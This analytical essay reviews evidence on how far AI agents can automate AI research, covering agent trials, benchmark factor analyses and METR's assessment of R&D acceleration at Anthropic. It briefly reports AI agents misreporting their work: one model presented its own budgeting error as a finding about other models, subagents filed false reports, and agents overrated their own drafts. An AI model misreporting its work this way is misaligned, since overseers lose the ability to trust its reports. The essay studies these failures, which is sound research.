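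The main results also come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model chosen because its training ended before the papers appeared. Smaller checks with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave comparable averages, but those models aren't recent either. AutoHRS covers three stages of research but doesn't test a whole project, because every stage starts from the human paper and a bad idea therefore can't spoil the experiments that follow it.

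GPT-6 Astra classified 78% of the agents' ideas as mainly combining elements of the reference papers. This is the most informative result, and it doesn't depend on likeness to one particular paper. In a sample of 20 that people checked by hand, 17 of the agents' ideas fitted this description and none of the human ideas did. Recombination can produce deep results, as the proofs of 2026 showed, but these agents seem to have relied on it far more than the researchers who write highly rated papers do.

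### Six models at a research organization

The most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, when six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas. Some tasks were research, such as designing a study, writing a short report or investigating AI data centers, while others involved graphics or interactive tools. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would have, its own workspace and one attempt without help. Staff graded the output against the standard they expect of colleagues.

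Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

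This mistake shows how a project can fail even when its parts seem to work. The code ran, the numbers were real and the write-up described them. Astra only had to ask why so many answers were missing. If nobody had read the setup, the next study might have been based on the false finding.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

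That last weakness makes it harder for an agent to decide when a project is finished, because an agent that overrates its own draft has no reason to start again. The CRUX agents had a less generous reviewer, but it still mostly rated their papers as weak rejects, while experts judged them much more harshly.

A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks, because a piece of work with one serious fault may be unusable. Shortfalls compound across requirements as errors do across the steps of a long project. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and a colleague can often repair a draft quickly, so a model at 82% may save a lot of work. But the replacement reading depends on how often the work needs no repair.

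If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's rise from 65% to 82% in about a month suggests that the failures are not permanent. Astra's average did not change.

### Missing ability or poor conditions

If a failure disappears when someone rewrites the instructions or the scaffold, it probably wasn't caused by a missing ability. By that standard, some of the failures in these studies are minor. For example, a program can count pages and reject a paper that is too long. A bug in the CRUX scaffold reset the Personas agent 5 times and the TabPFN agent 14 times, with each agent losing some context each time. This may have contributed to the instruction drift, though the TabPFN agent didn't fail in a noticeably different way despite having far more resets. The coordinating agent checked for false reports by subagents and found all five, which shows how well a simple instruction can work.

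Misjudging a budget looks more like a product of training. Models learn largely from text by people, who take weeks to read and revise a paper many times. An agent can do this in hours, and it may stop early because that would be a lot of work for a person. Early stopping also occurred on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents post-train small models. The organizers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. In CRUX's repeat, the scaffold resumed the agent automatically, which fixed the early stopping, but the agent then overspent. A scaffold that keeps an agent working therefore also needs to help it divide its money between exploring, testing and writing.

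The conditions are less likely to explain why the agents gave up on ideas too soon. CRUX had seen this in earlier trials and told the agents to spend 48 hours exploring before they began to write. But a subagent could waive the rule by rating the exploration as sufficient, and the agents still gave up too soon. The organizers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using records of the trials, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, which is much the same error it was supposed to correct.

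The length of the work alone was not the obstacle for the agents. In an earlier CRUX experiment, a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without help. It is fairly clear when an app is finished, and many of its faults show up when someone runs it.

More reasoning did help. In the trials, Opus 4.8 worked on the same two questions without extended reasoning. It skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that the organizers didn't ask the original authors to review them. The final papers were better but had the same kinds of failure. One would expect this if judgment in a long project draws on general reasoning and the models don't yet have enough of it.

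Of the agents' failures, their uncreative response to criticism is the most likely to reflect a missing ability, because they had been told what was wrong. CRUX's members disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or getting locked into an early belief. Training may also be partly responsible. Agents can do well on many verifiable tasks by improving what they already have, and few training tasks can reward an agent for throwing away four days' work because the question needed a different approach. Adding a caveat is also the easiest way to make a criticized claim defensible.

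If AI reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use them to supply that reward. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because their AI reviewers rightly rejected both papers. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and harsher reviews on *SoundnessBench* were no more accurate.

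## Whether research skill rises with general capability

Outsiders can't tell why Claude Fable improved so quickly on Epoch AI's own tasks. Fable 5.2 may be a better model in general, or Anthropic may have trained it on similar work. If research skill rises with general capability, the first explanation should be enough. Testing that requires measuring general capability separately from research skill, which is hard to do.

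### One factor behind many benchmarks

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind them all. Researchers now run the same kind of analysis on AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They put every benchmark on a common scale and calculate how strongly each pair correlates across models. Then they look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the total variation is

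$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) from a leaderboard in July 2026. The average correlation between the 12 benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair had correlated at that level, the first principal component would have explained 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79.4%. The second component was smaller than random numbers would produce, so Zhu's test kept only one factor.

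Other studies also find a large general factor, but they differ on how much of the variance it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with perhaps two further factors above chance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. The lowest figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks and estimated many missing scores.

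Models' scores on different creative tasks are also correlated. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation between 83 models across six creative domains. But this doesn't show whether the models that are good at creative tasks are also good at everything else, so originality could still be a separate ability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into a single score for each model. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because models have taken different tests and the older tests have become too easy to tell new models apart. The ECI instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, much as exam boards compare students who sat different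 papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores change around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the ECI should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

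The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores relative to those two. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index partly overlaps with AI research, since it includes WeirdML and several coding benchmarks.

### Why everything rises together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The transfer reading is correct only if something like the deep world holds.

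A general factor can appear without any common ability if all the skills improve over time. Suppose twelve skills have nothing in common except that newer models are better at each, and release date accounts for half of the variation in every one. Each pair of skills then has a correlation of 0.5, and by the formula above, the first component accounts for 54% of the total variation.

In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that release date can also inflate its own correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

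Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2026) studied open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for scale. The transfer reading could still hold, because if making a model bigger improves everything, then general training improves skills that nobody targeted, whether or not a single "ability" is responsible.

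The harder problem is that companies choose what to improve. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent draws from a population the way people are. Developers design each model to beat the last, train on overlapping text and optimize for known benchmarks. Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived. That would suggest growing specialization, but the later figure comes from only four models.

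The variation left after removing the general factor is better evidence of specialization. In Epoch AI's data, models scored high on the next component if they were good at agent tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that hadn't also made the models exceptional at mathematics. By May 2026 the mathematics gap might have been narrowing, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), but that could be because general ability caught up or because Anthropic started working on mathematics.

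Models with similar ECIs can still differ a lot in practice, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's own work.

### TasteVal against the ECI

*TasteVal* offers the closest thing to a direct test of the transfer reading. It plots 17 frontier models' compute multipliers (their experimental efficiency relative to experts) against their ECI scores. With the multiplier on a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounts for 85% of the variation. Models with higher general capability are clearly better at this part of research.

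But release date does nearly as well, at 82%. If each chart gets two lines instead of one, date accounts for 96% and the ECI for 95%. So we learn almost nothing from the ECI about these models' research skill that we couldn't learn from their release dates. Anything else that grew steadily between 2023 and 2026, including the amount of research-specific training, could fit about as well.

The two-line fit changes slope at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 with an ECI of 153.5. Before that, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points. Afterwards it doubled every 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. A 10-point gain in general capability therefore went with this much improvement:

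$$2^{10/15.7}\approx 1.6 \quad\text{before, and}\quad 2^{10/4.6}\approx 4.5 \quad\text{after.}$$

The interval for the second figure runs from about 2.2 to 9.4, so even its low end is above the old rate.

General capability also rose faster after the break, but not nearly enough to explain the acceleration. These rates and the doubling times of 14.0 and 3.0 months imply that the ECI rose by about 13 points a year before the break and 18 after. That is 1.4 times as fast, while the multiplier grew 4.7 times as fast. The rest of the acceleration comes from a 3.4-fold increase in the research skill gained per ECI point.

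#### A fault in the measurement

The way *TasteVal* joins its reference points is an obvious possible cause of the apparent change in slope. It compares old models with GPT-4, later ones with the human experts and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converts everything into expert units. The conversion rates vary up to ninefold between tasks, and an error in one of them would shift the scores of every model on one side of the join together.

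The timing doesn't fit, however, because each model is matched to the reference nearest to it in release date, which puts the switch from GPT-4 to the experts around the end of 2024, a year before the break. The acceleration also remained when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts. They ran that check against release date, not the ECI, but a bad conversion would have distorted both charts, since both use the same multipliers.

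The ECI's scale is a more serious worry. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point depends on modeling assumptions, as with IQ. If each point above 153.5 covered 3.4 times as much ability as each point below, research skill would rise with general capability at a constant rate. The acceleration over time is real on either scale, but the claim that research skill outpaced general capability depends on the ECI's intervals being equal.

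#### A threshold or a change in training

If the steepening is real, research may need some general ability that models only recently acquired. How much an agent gains from a long series of experiments depends on how well it learns from the results. The runs show signs of this. The older model o1 often found one working solution and then just adjusted its settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

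Alternatively, companies may have started training for this kind of work. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be optimizing directly for it, but they can't see the training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both improved quickly after the break, which is consistent either with a threshold that any sufficiently capable model would cross or with the two companies adopting similar training at about the same time.

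With only 17 points, the chart leaves room for an intermediate explanation. Developers may have trained models on long coding and agent tasks for commercial reasons, and this may have improved the models' performance on experiments more than it raised their ECI scores. Such training isn't aimed at research, so the transfer reading would still hold in a weaker form, with some kinds of general training helping research far more than others.

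### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Much research work has no answer that a program can check, so it matters a great deal whether this training also improves performance on that kind of work.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. After reinforcement learning, its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When the same model instead learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, the average fell as low as 21.1, so the training method matters as well as the subject. But 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one conversation test,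 instruction-following barely changed, and a program could score all four tests.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different prompts with different rewards. A verifier rewarded only correct final answers. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. The last two columns give the percentage of open-ended responses that a judge preferred to a reference model's.

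| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

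Training on mathematics with a verifier gave the model 45% of the improvement that chat training gave it on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer from a subject that has little to do with conversation, but it seems to have a limit. Another 4-billion-parameter model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more checkable training didn't make up for the kind of reward it lacked.

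The model trained on chat, by contrast, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, trailing mainly on the hardest competition problems. In this experiment, open-ended training generalized better than mathematics training.

These results are weaker evidence about research. A language model judged the open-ended responses, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. The gap remained, though, on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8). The models were also small and wrote single replies, and a pleasing reply is much easier to recognize than a good research direction. Unscored skills can lag in frontier models too, as Baig and colleagues found for judging safety proposals.

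### When research training counts as scaling

There is some evidence that targeted training adds skills that general training leaves out. In another example, small models trained on journals' past decisions placed research pitches better than much more capable general-purpose models did.

A believer in scaling can reply that training a model on research tasks is also scaling, since it uses the same algorithms with more computation and data. Developers already mix many kinds of task in reinforcement learning, and nobody counts training models on code as a failure of scaling. I think this reply is right about the replacement reading, where it doesn't matter how a model got good enough. But it is incompatible with the transfer reading, according to which no such training is necessary.

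The reply goes wrong when its defenders use it to explain every possible outcome. They can credit scaling if a model improves after research training, and say the developers haven't scaled enough if it doesn't. No experiment could refute that claim, which predicts only that some training will eventually work. To make it refutable, they have to specify the skill, the permitted training and the amount of computation in advance. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a model with ten times the training computation of Fable 5.2, and no practice at choosing research problems, will choose them as well as senior researchers.

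The distinction also has practical consequences. Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world, developers must pay for every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark. Yin and colleagues' training runs each used about 61,000 responses, which were cheap to produce and score. The same number of attempts at *TasteVal*'s tasks, at $282 a run, would cost about $17 million, which a frontier company can afford. But spending more doesn't produce a score for choosing the right problem, so if research skills need their own training, the scored parts of the job could keep improving while the unscored parts fall behind.

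### An experiment to separate the two

A company could settle much of this by training several versions of one model from the same checkpoint. All would have read the same machine learning literature in pretraining, and all would get the same amount of further computation. Only the practice tasks would differ:

| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| General | Mathematics, software, law and other work, with no AI research |
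| Other science | The same mixture, with a fifth of it replaced by long computational projects in another science |
| AI research | The same mixture, with a fifth of it replaced by AI research projects of similar length |

The gain of the general version over the starting checkpoint would measure transfer. The difference between the general and other-science versions would show what practice at running experiments adds, and the difference between the other-science and AI-research versions would show what is specific to AI research. Without the other-science version, a benefit from any long experimental project would look like a benefit from studying AI.

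The company would repeat this with several amounts of training and fit

$$\log_2 M = a + bG + cR,$$

where *M* is the compute multiplier, *G* is a general score from tests that contain no AI research, and *R* is the amount of research practice. The transfer reading predicts a clearly positive *b* even among versions with no research practice, and a small *c*. If there is a threshold, *b* should become steeper above some value of *G* in those versions too. A steepening only in the versions that practiced research would point to training.

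Each version should also choose its own problems and write proposals, which other researchers would carry out and grade without knowing who or what wrote them. People should do the same under the same conditions. Otherwise the experiment would not measure the skills that are hardest to train for.

Eight tasks would be too few. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared two ways of running Opus 4.8 on their eight tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.67. With that much noise, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one version were about 1.9 times as efficient as another. The number of tasks needed to detect a ratio *q* is roughly

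$$8\left(\frac{0.63}{\ln q}\right)^2,$$

which comes to 64 for a ratio of 1.25. At six runs per task and $282 a run, testing each version would cost about $108,000, far less than training it. The company would also need to train each version more than once, because two runs of reinforcement learning can turn out quite differently.

Outsiders could try a version of this with an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 already has a compute multiplier of 0.59, so it is good enough at experiments for the differences to show. But outsiders wouldn't know how much research practice the model had already had. If it had already had a lot, adding more might do little, even if research practice was what made it good at experiments.

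## How much research AI does inside AI companies

AI companies can watch models do research every day, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing what they see. They count the code that models write, ask employees how much more they get done, estimate how much time AI saves, and track how fast their models improve. All of these numbers have risen quickly, but they measure how much AI helps researchers, and AI could help a lot without being able to replace any of them.

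### Code written and hours worked

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research, and the 80% figure covers only part of the engineering. Because the figure is based on who typed the code, it leaves out the work of an engineer who decides what a program should do, has Claude write it and rejects some of the drafts.

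AI also makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues from this growth that coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. Eightfold growth doesn't fit these assumptions, so Kwa infers that the extra code must be substituting for some of the other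 work.

The argument assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. One reply to Kwa described using easily produced code to test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa also says others at METR disagree.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures AI use in hours rather than lines of code. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been below the total time people worked. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher's agent usage would have cost more than $600 a day, and usage in the top tenth more than $7,000.

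An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, though. In one day, an agent might write code that would take a person a week, or it might spend the whole day monitoring a training run, which is one of the uses that grew noticeably in 2026.

### Why large gains on tasks shrink

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

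$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

By Amdahl's law, if 80% of the work is done ten times as fast, the whole is only about 3.6 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 10x |

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up also take a larger share of researchers' time. In the 80% example, their share rises from 20% to 71%. OpenAI expects this shift, and expects the least automatable tasks to become the main limit on progress.

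AI can therefore make research much faster without replacing researchers. If choosing problems and judging results took 10% of researchers' hours, AI that did everything else could make the job nearly ten times as fast while people still made all of those choices. That share is plausible, given how little time Owen's interviewees spent on planning.

The formula works only if people keep doing the same work, and in practice they don't. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of its own staff using coding agents. It divided the time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI, estimating the latter as the total of the ten-minute windows in which the person typed something. If an agent helps someone finish a ten-hour analysis in one hour, the factor is 10. But if nobody would have spent ten hours on that analysis without AI, the company gains only the value of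 the analysis, which may be very small.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked about value separately from speed, defining value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

A controlled trial avoids relying on people's impressions, and METR ran one in early 2025. Developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI probably sped developers up, but its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

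### Experiments need computing power

Research also uses computing power, which better reasoning can save but not replace. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts on *TasteVal*, but it still had to run the experiments. Forethought, a research group, notes that a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, though more efficient algorithms can reduce how much each experiment needs.

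An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and within a week the GPUs allocated to them fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments they wanted to run. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher that month, but its supply of computing power had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

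### The fourfold survey figure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that the model made staff roughly four times as productive. The card also estimated that AI would have to help about ten times as much to double the company's overall rate of progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both figures. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind the first one or what it asked, and "four times as productive" can mean very different things. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. The most demanding meaning, which the post calls *serial labor acceleration*, is that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast,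 including thinking and meetings. This is much more useful than extra staff, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate.

In this demanding sense, the post's low-confidence guess was about 1.55x. It supposes that progress in algorithms depends on labor and on computing power for experiments:

$$\text{algorithmic progress}=L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where *L* is the labor acceleration and *C* is the increase in computing power. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With *C* held at 1, the formula gives these results:

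| Labor acceleration | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

On this model, progress doubles when labor is accelerated about 5x, while Anthropic's statement implies that doubling takes around 40x. The exponents are guesses, and the post gives 0.3 to 0.7 as a plausible range for labor. But even at 0.3, a 40-fold acceleration would more than double the pace of progress. Either Anthropic had a very different model of progress, or its survey didn't measure labor acceleration. The second seems more likely, and according to the post, the survey may have mostly captured "vibes".

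An earlier Anthropic survey had similar problems. The company used it in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

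METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research. But it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that this kind of acceleration was well under way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free for the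 work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

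Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that, according to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. People made that change, and another new training method could have had a similar effect in 2025. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup.

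METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI is the weakest part of the public case, because it is the claim that matters most here and outsiders can't check it.

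In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit a one-time jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The jump might have come from training a larger kind of model. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and the unreleased models' scores support METR's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump was a defensible reading of the public models but doesn't fit once the unreleased ones are included.

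#### What Anthropic withheld

METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is believable, since a list of working methods and remaining obstacles would be very useful to a competitor. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

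Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticizing redactions might cost it future access to companies, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

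Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private report's indicators.

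Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had.

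#### A measure that is harder to game

A benchmark index can rise because developers train for the benchmarks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. An alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published how theirs had fallen over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make its models much better at research without any change in loss.

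### How much faster researchers are working

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, Cotra estimates that it has sped up researchers' labor by around 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. Larger training runs supply part of AI progress, so algorithmic progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experimental computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate further.

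Anthropic staff informally report about 12x, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. This is weak support, because METR itself criticized the earlier survey on the grounds that people answer such questions badly.

The estimate also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it raised progress to about 1.8 times the old rate. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would take a labor acceleration of only 4.2x, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

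By Amdahl's law, a 4.2-fold acceleration is possible only if AI has sped up at least 76% of what researchers used to spend their time on, and a tenfold acceleration only if it has sped up at least 90%. These limits could be exceeded if AI improved the remaining work without shortening it, for example if experiments became easier to run and people made better decisions as a result. Otherwise, a tenfold acceleration means that AI already speeds up much work besides coding.

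In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strongest claims about computing power, which hold that faster researchers would hardly help without more GPUs. Computing power could still become a limit later, because each further gain in labor adds less if the number of GPUs stays the same.

### The decisions people still make

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It says it has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

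OpenAI studied what researchers delegate to its agents by sorting the text the agents produced into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text throughout.

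That last finding is less informative than it looks, because a choice between two research directions fits in a paragraph, while the code to pursue either one may run to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement about who makes the decisions is better evidence, though the company is describing itself.

Agents have taken over some work that used to require a colleague. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team ended them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

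Agents still need supervision on longer tasks. Their success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The success and intervention rates come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

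METR's findings at Anthropic were similar. According to Bot Mutiny, AI still needed people's help to make major advances in the core of model training, though researchers reported some "signs of life", so this may soon change. This fits the CRUX results, in which agents handled the engineering well but made poor decisions about the project as a whole.

People certainly account for a shrinking share of the hours spent on research. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so people are probably making a smaller share of the minor decisions too. It is much less clear whether AI has begun to make the largest decisions, such as which research directions a company funds.

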